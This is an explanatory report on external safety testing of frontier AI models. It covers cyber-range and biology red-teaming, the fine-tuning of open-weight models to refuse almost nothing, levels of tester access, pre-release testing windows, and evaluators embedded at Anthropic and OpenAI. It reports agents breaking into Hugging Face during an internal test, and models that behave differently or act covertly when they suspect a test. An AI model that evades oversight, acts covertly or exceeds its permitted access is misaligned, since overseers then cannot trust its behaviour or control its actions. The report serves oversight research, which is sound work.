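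Tools can matter as much. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that only Claude Mythos completed a break-in when the consulting firm tested the models. A cheap harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its work, then closed the gap. The original ranking was therefore a poor guide to which models attackers could use.

UK AISI's December 2026 test shows how much detail readers need. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes AISI's hardest simulated network to date, which imitates a company doing sensitive research. Unlike earlier networks, it contained no deliberate way in. The models began with a computer on the network and no login details. Their one goal was to recover the scrambled password of the research system's main administrator. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that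 finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. At least half of those runs would have failed under a cap of 50 million tokens, and the same model would have looked unreliable.

Other conditions made the attack easier:

- UK AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the result does not describe the public versions.
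- The network had automated protection, but no people or AI systems responding to the attack.
- A Windows feature that protects login secrets was off, because it worked badly inside the simulation.
- A set-up error let the models pass off their traffic as coming from inside the network, and so reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones.

Other conditions made the test harder. The models had no internet access or human help, and the institute calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol might also have succeeded with more time or better prompts.

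The test therefore supports the claim that GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards off and a foothold inside, can take over a small, well-built network that nobody is monitoring. UK AISI considers this result support for OpenAI's "Critical" rating. The test gives much weaker evidence about whether the model can break in from outside, and none about whether it can evade a security team. In the next version, the institute plans to test an outside start and an inside foothold separately.

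Irregular concluded more cautiously that GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Irregular tested the model on real software and hardware, and it solved 86 of 226 challenges but none at the highest level. This need not contradict UK AISI's result, because "hardened" referred to different targets in the two tests.

### When nobody can recall the model

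A developer that runs a model on its own computers can tighten a filter, ban an account or withdraw the model after release. It can't do any of this to copies of an open-weight model, whose weights (the learned numbers that make it up) anyone can download. OpenAI therefore had to consider what its open-weight model gpt-oss could do after attackers modified it, as well as what it would do as released.

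Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, assumed an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget of perhaps millions of dollars, who could retrain gpt-oss but not build such a model from scratch. They first trained the model to refuse almost no unsafe prompts. They then trained versions to be as capable as possible in hacking and in biology, where the model could use a web browser. They left out self-improvement, judging that the model was far from the "High" level and that extra training would not change this.

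The biology version scored one point above OpenAI's o3 model on one internal test and below it on the others. OpenAI had already rated o3 below "High", and its Safety Advisory Group concluded that the retrained versions also stayed below that level in both domains.

Few outsiders could have repeated this training, so they reviewed the method instead. Over several weeks, OpenAI shared records of the test runs and details of the training, collected recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting some of them. SecureBio also worked with OpenAI to run four of its biology tests on the retrained model, which scored about as well as o3. But the outsiders did not train their own dangerous version, and although reviewers can find flaws in an experiment, they cannot know what a different attacker's experiment would have produced. The review was a reasonable substitute given the cost of repeating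 the training, though it left OpenAI to make the most important measurement itself.

Because OpenAI could do little after releasing the model's weights, Wallace and colleagues also put more emphasis on how much danger gpt-oss would add to what people could already download. On most biology tests, another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level. This is relevant evidence, but a series of releases could each add a little danger and still pass this standard.

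Open weights will still be in circulation in a few years, when training that costs millions of dollars today may cost far less. Developers can try to remove dangerous knowledge before training so that they don't have to rely on a filter to hide it later. In October 2026, UK AISI found this effective for open-weight protein models but not necessarily durable once someone trains them further. Tests of open-weight models against today's attackers therefore have to leave a margin for better-equipped ones.

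### A two-week biology campaign, line by line

Suppose a developer hires six biologists for the last two weeks before a release. The scope might read as follows.

| Line | Choice |
|---|---|
| Question | Can the model help someone past the practical obstacles to making a known biological threat? |
| Attacker | A patient novice with no laboratory training, working alone and intending harm |
| Domain | Ten written scenarios, each with one obstacle; new biological agents and chemistry are out of scope |
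| Model version | A near-final checkpoint, trained to be helpful-only |
| Safeguards | Off |
| Tools | Web browsing, but no specialist biology software |
| Effort | Six people for ten eight-hour days, or 480 hours |
| Success | Two biologists outside the team agree that this attacker could carry out the resulting plan |

If the testers succeed in two of the ten scenarios, the developer can say that, without safeguards, the model seldom got a novice past these obstacles. It cannot draw conclusions about the filters, which were off, or about new biological agents, and it should be cautious in its claims about novices. UK AISI allows one to two weeks for its standard level of testing, which includes only some expert red teaming, and several weeks for the full version.

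If the attacker is instead a trained biologist and everything else stays the same, the testers can use their own knowledge to supply missing details, notice mistakes and ask for corrections. If they now succeed in eight scenarios, the conclusion becomes that the model gives substantial help to trained biologists, who are fewer than novices but far more likely to complete an attack. Both conclusions can be true of the same model, but only the one about novices bears directly on OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology.

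Testers also have to write their prompts as the attacker specified in the scope would. If the scope specifies a novice but the biologists testing the model write as themselves, their successes may raise a false alarm about what novices can do. UK AISI suggests taking the prompts from recorded conversations between inexperienced users and AI systems.

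## How much access and time testers get

The access and time a developer grants determine how much of the planned work testers can carry out. Six biologists who need ten days with a helpful-only model will learn much less from three days with a filtered one. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three things a developer can grant: access to the model, information about it, and time.

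### Model, information and time

With black-box access, testers send requests and read the answers, sometimes along with the model's chain of thought. Access still counts as black-box if testers can use early checkpoints or helpful-only versions, or switch filters off, because none of these lets them see inside the model.

Grey-box access is partial access to the model's workings. Testers can retrain the model on their own data, see how the filters respond to a request, and observe some activations, the numbers a model computes internally. They can also read log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each possible next token, whereas an ordinary query shows only the token it picked. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts, a tester who asks 100 times has about a 90 per cent chance of never seeing it (0.999^100 ≈ 0.90). With log-probabilities,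 the tester can calculate how likely that answer is, but only for wordings they have thought of.

White-box access lets testers change activations as well as read them, retrain the model towards any objective they choose, and examine the filters separately from the model. They need not receive a copy of the weights, since they can do all this through an interface on the developer's servers. (Working inside the company, with employee-like access, is a different arrangement.)

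A developer can tell testers, in more or less detail, about the training data, the set-up in which the model will run, the developer's own tests, and its safeguards. OpenAI once gave METR only an assurance that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. A more open developer would describe its methods and sample sizes. The most open would share full reports and red-teaming transcripts, which would let an outsider judge whether a model scored low because it lacked the ability or because the test was poor.

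In one to three weeks, testers can run the tools they already have and find obvious weaknesses. With more time, they can build tests for the particular model, fix tests that break, and check whether surprising results repeat.

More access can sometimes make up for less time. Log-probabilities, for example, save time because testers need fewer samples. But a team with three days can't make much use of hundreds of pages of documents. And however much documentation testers have, they can't easily find a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a secret trigger, just by prompting the model.

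### Three access levels

Charnock and colleagues combine these dimensions into three levels.

| Level | What testers get | Time | What they can catch | What they can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access and minimal information | At least 20 business days | Obvious weaknesses; abilities hidden by refusals or filters | Rare behaviours, backdoors, abilities that appear only after retraining |
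| AL2 | Grey-box access and substantial information | At least 20 business days | Abilities brought out by retraining; errors from small samples; weak points in filters | Deception or deliberate underperformance visible only in activations |
| AL3 | White-box access and comprehensive information | More than 20 business days | Some concealed behaviour; mistakes in the developer's own tests | Signals that the tools misread or that nobody looks for |

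They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for significant jumps in ability, and AL3 for larger jumps or releases that depend on the test results. They think developers could offer AL2 today. The case for AL3 is less certain, because the evidence that white-box methods find more problems comes from open models. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried these methods on a closed model. Higher levels should also reduce false alarms, since testers have more context and can rerun a test before reporting a danger.

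The levels also combine things that developers grant separately. A tester might get the helpful-only model and full chain of thought that AL1 requires, but only a quarter of the testing time.

### Documented access windows

Testers spend only part of their access window testing. A seven-day window usually contains five working days, and testers need some of those to connect their software and write up the results.

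miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the durations disclosed in system cards and evaluators' reports. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research, with human spot checks and corrections, and miclchen advises anyone who needs verified figures to check the originals. The table gives the figures for 2025 and 2026, plus Charnock and colleagues' estimate of the testing time for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

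| Model and release | Tester | Calendar access | Time spent testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | Not stated |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Not stated | Mostly within one week |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | Not stated | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Began four weeks before release | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | Began seven days before release | Less than a week |
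| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Not stated | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | Not stated | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | US CAISI | One week | At least 2–3 days of red teaming |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | Not stated | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | US CAISI | One week | Not stated |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo Research | Began 12 days before release | Less than the 12 days |
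| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | Not stated | 8 days |

A testing window can be much longer than the time spent red teaming. US CAISI had a one-week window for Opus 4.5, but may have spent as little as two or three days of it red teaming. The two figures for o3, 15 days and three weeks, would agree if OpenAI was counting working days. The amount of testing also depends on staffing. Microsoft put more than 70 experts on GPT-5 over several weeks, and a smaller team would have done far less in that time.

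Many developers disclose no duration, so these cases may not be typical. They also don't show a steady decline. METR had only six days with o1-preview in September 2024, less than with any model in the table for which METR's access or testing time is clear.

### The Claude Opus 4.6 case

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on February 5, 2026. UK AISI had tested it for three working days, and US CAISI had a one-week window. Apollo Research received its first checkpoint on Saturday, January 24, and a second two days later.

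Apollo decided not to give a formal assessment. It expected that developing the experiments it needed would take "a significant amount of time", according to the system card passage that miclchen quotes. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) suggests why Apollo's existing tests might not have been enough. Opus 4.6 was one of several models that speculated in their reasoning about whether they were being tested. If a model behaves well because it suspects a test, its good behaviour is weak evidence of what it will do elsewhere.

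Anthropic's own staff had far more access. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), they tested multiple checkpoints throughout training, including helpful-only ones, and counted the highest score any checkpoint achieved. They also suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested and ran behavioural tests on the altered model.

Even so, the model's scores on autonomous AI research benchmarks had roughly reached the threshold below which Anthropic could easily rule out the need for its next level of protections. The company still ruled out that need, relying mainly on qualitative impressions of the model's abilities and a survey of its employees. The card includes a section on "evaluation integrity under time pressure".

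In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi thought Anthropic was right to release the model under the protections it chose, but also thought its process was "breaking down". Both could be true, since a hurried process can still lead to the right decision. Apollo's refusal was more useful than a rushed clean result, because readers learned from it that an important question was still open. However, the card's table of contents lists "External testing from Apollo Research", so someone who read only that could easily assume Apollo had reached a verdict.

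### What the 20-day benchmark says

Testing time is usually compared against a standard of 20 business days, which comes from two texts. Appendix 3.4 of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which sets out commitments for the companies that sign it, calls at least 20 business days "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, calls at least 20 "often necessary" for the various stages of an evaluation "when assessing substantially novel systems".

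Neither the Code nor AEF-1 sets 20 days as a minimum for every test. The Code's "most" allows for exceptions, and AEF-1 includes no claim that a small update needs that long. Charnock and colleagues read the Code more strictly, as requiring signatories to give evaluators at least 20 days in most cases, and even their lowest level includes that period.

It is also not entirely clear which evaluators the Code's access provisions cover. Apollo cites Appendix 3.4 for the access that in-house evaluators should have. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compares nine developers in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). It interprets the Code as promising outside evaluators adequate access, information and time as well. It also notes that a developer need not use outside evaluators if it has already shown that the model is comparably safe to another, or if it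 cannot find qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts.

By this standard, the documented windows are short. UK AISI had three working days with Opus 4.6, or 15 per cent of the benchmark. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 from April 2 to 9, which is six weekdays, or 30 per cent. Only METR's window for GPT-5 may have reached 20 working days, the exact number of weekdays from its first access until the day before release. METR tested for three weeks of that time, and it is unclear whether its access lasted until the end.

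A short testing window harms an evaluation less when testers bring finished tests, as SecureBio did. It does the most harm when testers find that their tests no longer work on the new model and have to write new ones.

### Why developers set limits

Developers worry first about keeping their secrets. Researchers have shown that log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture, and sharing an evaluator with competitors adds to the risk of a leak. Developers also worry about misuse. A helpful-only model helps honest testers measure the risk of a cyberattack, but it would just as readily help a malicious tester plan one. A leaked list of holes in the filters would help attackers get past them.

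Developers also limit access and testing time for practical reasons. Staff have to set up the access and supervise it, often just before a launch, when they are busiest. A long testing window can delay the launch, or leave testers with a version that differs from the final one.

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, try to match precautions to particular risks. They wrote for RUSI, a British defence think tank, with Google's support and input from 39 experts. Their access-risk matrix rates eight types of access against eight security risks. "High" means that the access is a primary route to the harm, "medium" that it makes the harm meaningfully easier, and "low" that it contributes only indirectly. These are some of the ratings:

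| Type of access | Model theft | Tampering with the model | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending queries and reading outputs | Medium | Not applicable | High | Low |
| Reading the model's internals | High | Not applicable | Medium | High |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | Not applicable | Medium | Low | High |
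| Evaluation data and results | Not applicable | Low | Medium | High |

The authors conclude that access to change the model's internals is the riskiest type, but that every type carries some risk. Even someone with only black-box access could train an imitation of the model on large numbers of its answers.

They call the ratings indicative, and many of their examples of past harm did not involve evaluators. The leak of Meta's LLaMA is one of the examples that come closest. In 2023 Meta gave the model's weights to approved researchers, and the weights soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. But a tester working through a developer's interface never holds the weights.

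The matrix has no separate row for helpful-only models, which are among the most useful versions to both testers and criminals. It also leaves out the risk that testers with restricted access will miss a dangerous ability. It is therefore a poor guide to how much access to grant, though it can help a developer protect the access it does grant.

Hurel and colleagues match each risk with controls, such as accounts that expire automatically, logged sessions, hardware security keys and a duty to destroy data afterwards. Charnock and colleagues add on-site reading rooms for sensitive documents, a dedicated liaison to save staff time, and standard terms to shorten negotiations. Banks, drug companies and other regulated businesses already use many of these measures when outsiders inspect them.

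These controls address worries about theft well and worries about misuse only partly, but they don't give testers more time before launch. A developer that wants testers to have four weeks has to plan for it. It can have them start on earlier checkpoints and then retest the final version. In 2024, for example, red teamers began working on early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o about ten weeks before launch.

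### The case for white-box access

In May 2026, Apollo Research and the auditing institute AVERI argued that black-box tests are becoming less reliable for finding models that deceive their overseers. The problem is evaluation awareness, which is when a model recognises or suspects that it is being tested. In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. Removing passages about being tested raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent, while inserting such passages lowered it from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. Testers with standard black-box access cannot edit a model's reasoning in this way.

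Reading a model's reasoning may not be enough either, because the model can suspect that it is being tested without writing this down. Anthropic examined the activations of Claude Mythos Preview and found unspoken evaluation awareness at a rate of 6.5 per cent, compared with 0.8 per cent for awareness that the model put into words.

Apollo makes three requests:

- Evaluators should get the raw chain of thought, the ability to retrain the model, versions with fewer safeguards, and activations.
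- If a developer can turn down a model's sense of being tested, outside evaluators should be able to do the same.
- Outside evaluators should have access equivalent to that of internal ones, unless the developer can show that they don't need it or that an alternative works as well.

The most persuasive request outside testers can make is for the same access as the developer's own testers, since the developer has already built the tools and found them worth using. For example, Anthropic had suppressed evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6, the model that Apollo felt it could not assess in the time available. But outsiders can only request methods they know about, so equal access depends on developers disclosing how they test.

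The second request involves changing a model's internals, the type of access that Hurel and colleagues rate as riskiest. A single preset control on the developer's own servers would be much safer than freedom to alter anything, and would probably be enough for this purpose. Apollo has an interest in the outcome because this kind of testing is its business. Its argument is also specific to deception, and a chemist checking whether a model gives correct instructions may gain more from an extra week of testing than from access to the model's activations.

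### What different developers grant

The Future of Life Institute's index reports the deepest access and the longest continuous testing period that each developer gave any outside tester before release. Much of this information comes from the companies' own survey answers.

| Developer and model | Deepest access reported | Longest window |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Helpful-only model; chain of thought for those who need it | More than two weeks, up to three |
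| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Model with filters disabled | More than two weeks, up to three |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Pre-release checkpoints with full chain of thought | Not given |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Helpful-only model | Not given |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Not given | Not given |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | No outside testing commissioned | None |

The index found no public mention of such testing by DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta capped evaluators' queries, though at higher limits than for ordinary customers. Such caps can distort results, because UK AISI found that tests with small computing budgets understate what agents can do.

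OpenAI's figure of up to three weeks for GPT-5.5 is the longest any tester had, so it is consistent with SecureBio's eight days and doesn't show how long testers typically got. Testers also get different levels of access. OpenAI gave UK AISI more than black-box access for GPT-5.5, showing it prototype safeguards, the design of the monitoring system and the monitors' chains of thought.

Some developers reported less generous access than before. In the Winter 2025 edition of its index, the Future of Life Institute recorded a window of more than three and up to five weeks for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. xAI reported giving unnamed evaluators a helpful-only Grok 4 for more than five weeks, which would exceed the 20-day benchmark, but the institute found no such details for Grok 4.1. Z.ai reported that a Chinese state research academy tested GLM-4.6 with no limit on queries, but it reported no outside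 testing for GLM-5. OpenAI's range was the same for GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Testers can also lose pre-release access. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that UK AISI did not get to test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, when Anthropic limited its use to selected US organisations. In earlier rounds, testers had worked with early versions of Anthropic's safeguards, and the company had changed them in response to the findings. UK AISI could still test Mythos 5.1 later, but its findings would come too late to change the safeguards before launch.

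## Testers working inside the company

In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators work within a developer, usually in its offices, with employee-like access to its systems, staff and documents. White-box access covers a single model, whereas an embedded assessment also covers how the company uses its models, including what work it gives them, which systems the models can reach and who checks what they do. In a September 2026 paper led by researchers at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, Charnock and colleagues propose giving these evaluators the same access as employees who assess similar risks.

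### Why testing a checkpoint is not enough

Developers use models internally long before releasing them, and some are never released. These models write code, run experiments, and train or monitor other models, often with a great deal of autonomy. A model that sabotaged this work could do serious damage before any pre-release tester had seen it. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

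The danger also depends on the model's surroundings. An agent that can reach the company's training systems unobserved is more dangerous than the same agent in a sealed environment, but a tester who sends requests through an interface cannot see those surroundings. A developer could build a copy of its internal set-up for outsiders, but the original changes constantly, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether the copy was accurate.

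Some warning signs appear only during training. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which explicit remarks by OpenAI's o3 about being tested rose from 2 per cent to over 20 per cent during one stage of training. A tester with only the final version could measure the last figure but could not see the rise or trace it to particular training data. Behaviour can also become less visible as training continues, so finding no problem in the final version does not rule out an earlier one.

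Ordinary pre-release testing is still useful. Charnock and colleagues accept that evaluators can test a final checkpoint through an interface without working inside the company.

Working on site can also protect the developer's secrets. Remote access exposes login details to the internet and relies on the evaluator's security, whereas a developer can give visitors company laptops and stop them from taking copies home. However, visitors may overhear conversations about unrelated projects, and employees may tell them about concerns they have not raised with management. Companies may see this as a risk, but it is also one of the better reasons to have evaluators on site.

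### The pilot at Anthropic and the investigation at OpenAI

The first embedded assessment was METR's pilot at Anthropic, which METR reported on March 26, 2026. One METR staff member spent three weeks red teaming some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. The pilot showed that embedded testing was feasible, but it could not support a general conclusion about Anthropic's safety because one person had examined only part of one safeguard.

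The second assessment followed the Hugging Face attack. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, went to OpenAI to find out how its agents had behaved and why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms in unusual detail:

| Term | What happened |
|---|---|
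| Time on site | Two days planned; six in the end, over three visits between July 29 and August 16 |
| Dates in scope | June 26 to July 13, set by OpenAI |
| Out of scope | Earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, OpenAI's investigation process and its planned fixes |
| Main evidence | About 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, and over 70,000 messages and files |
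| Money | No payment; roughly $400,000 in free credits for using OpenAI's models |
| Redaction | OpenAI could remove any non-public information beyond the general scope and terms of the work |

OpenAI deserves credit for the extra days. It invited the team back first to clear up questions about the data, and then to examine a fuller set of transcripts after METR reported that the earlier set was incomplete. Even so, the three people spent at most 18 person-days on site over six days. They had far more material than they could read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that METR calls "often-unreliable". Charnock and colleagues add that the team could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data.

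The team's private report to OpenAI quoted over 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others. METR states on the first page that, except where the report notes otherwise, "OpenAI redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". This assurance is useful, but readers have to trust METR's judgement of what was important, and it does not cover the subjects that OpenAI had placed out of scope. METR could explain what the agents did during those weeks but could not establish whether OpenAI had responded well.

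### Can an invited guest be independent?

The argument against such terms is that the company being investigated chooses the period, supplies the evidence, reads the draft and can remove material from it, while the investigators hope to be invited back. In a September 9 letter, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) accused OpenAI of "taking steps to limit independent accountability" and asked whether the company had restricted METR's and Redwood's access to information.

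METR concedes part of this argument in a footnote. When writing the report, as with its *Frontier Risk Report*, it had its relationships with companies in mind and was "consciously aware" that its findings might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. These considerations affected its judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. METR also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

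METR replies that it stands by its substantive claims and conclusions on the questions in scope. It adds that OpenAI answered its questions, supplied more data on request and let outsiders in while OpenAI's own investigation was still running. METR considers this a strong precedent.

The reply is reasonable on the facts. METR disclosed its terms, and a company that expected only hostility might not have let anyone in. But emphasis and tone influence what most readers take away from a long technical report, and METR admits that its relationship with developers affected the drafting. The report is therefore better evidence of what the agents did than of how harshly to judge OpenAI for it.

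### Designing an embedded assessment

Charnock and colleagues discuss seven design questions. One is which systems to examine, and they recommend starting with the monitoring of internal agents, the limits on what those agents can do, and whether models behave as intended. Another is how much to publish. Their answers to the other five are as follows:

| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
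| How do evaluators get information? | Systems, staff, documents | All three |
| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, a flexible one, or continuously | Continuously |
| When do they come, if not continuously? | When the developer chooses, at regular intervals, after certain events, or unannounced | At regular intervals, with extra reviews after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms apply? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Agree on all four before starting |
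| Who hears about serious concerns? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, the board, or a government body | A named senior employee, then the board or another oversight body, and later a government body as a last resort |

Evaluators need several sources of information so they can check one against another. Testing a safeguard shows whether it works, documents show what the company believes about it, and staff can explain what nobody wrote down. Each source has drawbacks. Live tests can set off false alarms, interviews take up employees' time, and courts can order the release of sensitive documents. A US court, for instance, made the bank Capital One hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach.

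The paper uses resident inspectors as its model for how long testers should stay. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two inspectors at every nuclear plant. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, keeps staff permanently at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. Resident inspectors get to know a site, notice changes as they happen and can check that repairs last. AI developers change their internal systems often enough that a three-week review may soon be out of date.

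The comparison with nuclear and bank inspectors is a good argument for a permanent presence, but current embedded evaluators lack the inspectors' authority. The inspectors work for regulators, and a plant or bank cannot remove them for asking questions it dislikes. METR works at Anthropic by invitation. Certain senior bank examiners must also wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. Evaluators and developers would have to write such a rule into their own contracts.

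If evaluators cannot stay permanently, the timing of their reviews matters. A developer that chooses when to commission a review may do so when it expects favorable results. Regular reviews avoid this problem but give the company time to prepare. Event-based reviews concentrate effort after a serious incident or a large increase in a model's abilities, but often only the developer can see that such an event has happened. Unannounced visits, like those made to food and drug factories, would best show how the company normally works. They are harder to arrange at an AI company, where a visitor may need vetting, a company laptop and an escort.

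The most useful proposal on terms is that developers grant any relevant request for information by default and explain each refusal. Evaluators could then follow up surprises without predicting them in the contract. The paper also recommends protection for whistleblowers and a legal safe harbor, meaning a promise not to sue evaluators for good-faith work within the agreed scope.

Evaluators most need a way to escalate serious concerns when the company disagrees with them. METR's public report on the Anthropic pilot describes no formal procedure for handling such disagreements. A senior employee may lack the authority or incentive to act on a finding that is expensive to address, so Charnock and colleagues want the board as a second step. A government body could have powers to compel a response, but companies might be less willing to volunteer for evaluation if they could be reported to one.

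A general weakness of voluntary schemes is that a developer that hosts evaluators risks embarrassment and lawsuits over what they find, while a competitor that refuses avoids both. Charnock and colleagues think that a better reputation can make up for some of this risk. That may be true, but the benefit would be smallest for the companies with the most to hide.

### What companies promised in September 2026

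Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September that the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. He promised a review team ongoing access, desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's internal risk assessors. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged similar employee-like access on September 12. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support, according to Charnock and colleagues, but this does not commit either company to specific measures.

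Companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company could keep that promise without giving anyone employee-like access. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that the new assessments might "not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on the company's decisions.

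### What had happened by December

Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. The team had six members, with company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto publication of METR's conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic also named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and said it was in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face.

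METR started a larger assessment at Anthropic before the September pledges. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that it ran from August 12 to October 29 with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, or roughly 28 person-weeks, compared with three for the pilot. The team wanted to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which they could not learn by querying a model. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing, headcount and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

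Inside access also let METR compare Anthropic's public statements with what it had written privately. In August, Anthropic publicly described AI's boost to its research speed as significant but below a factor of two. The private version of the same report was less definite, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). It gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of July 15 was low. Although it depended on Anthropic for access, METR publicly disagreed with the company about its early-warning threshold, which METR thought the models had plausibly already crossed.

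However, readers cannot check most of the reasoning. According to METR, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. When the chair of a British parliamentary committee asked about this, Anthropic refused to provide the unredacted report. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, wrote in its December 4 reply, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, that the missing material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard for others to verify.

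OpenAI followed on November 16, announcing four pilots in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working within OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert the measures meant to control them. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which the model earns rewards for success. Goodfire, a company that studies models' internal workings, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, so its project resembles contract work more than outside scrutiny.

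Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms of the fourth pilot, a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment evaluations due to start in early December. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for further access. Transluce takes no payment and will disclose which requests OpenAI refused. It can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted findings. But Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Outsiders have the least chance of examining those models in any other way, so the restriction removes much of the public benefit of working inside the company.

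Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, praised OpenAI's choice of partners but concluded that the pilots did not meet Altman's pledge. Based on the published terms, that conclusion is correct for Transluce's pilot. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with broader and deeper access in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

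EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on December 4 that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. The restrictions could leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users. Apollo had secured the right to explain such limits publicly. By then, three of the embedded assessments described here had produced public reports, and METR had taken part in all three. OpenAI's four new pilots had not yet produced any.

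## How a finding reaches the developer and gets fixed

Testers reduce risk only if the developer can act on what they report. A single forbidden answer from a model becomes a finding only when the tester can show how to reproduce it, which version of the model and safeguards it affects, how much harm it could do, how wide a range of requests the attack works on, and how much skill an attacker would need. The developer then has to fix the problem, and somebody has to check that the fix works.

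### What makes an observation a finding

Most red-team observations do not lead to a fix. In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, a system that browses the web and runs code on a user's behalf. Before the release, 16 people with biosafety-relevant PhDs attacked its biological safeguards. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) records 179 submissions from them, including 25 complaints that the model refused too much. Only 16 submissions, about 9 per cent, scored above OpenAI's internal threshold for biological risk. OpenAI either patched each of these or decided on review that its policies allowed the content. The card does not give the number in each group.

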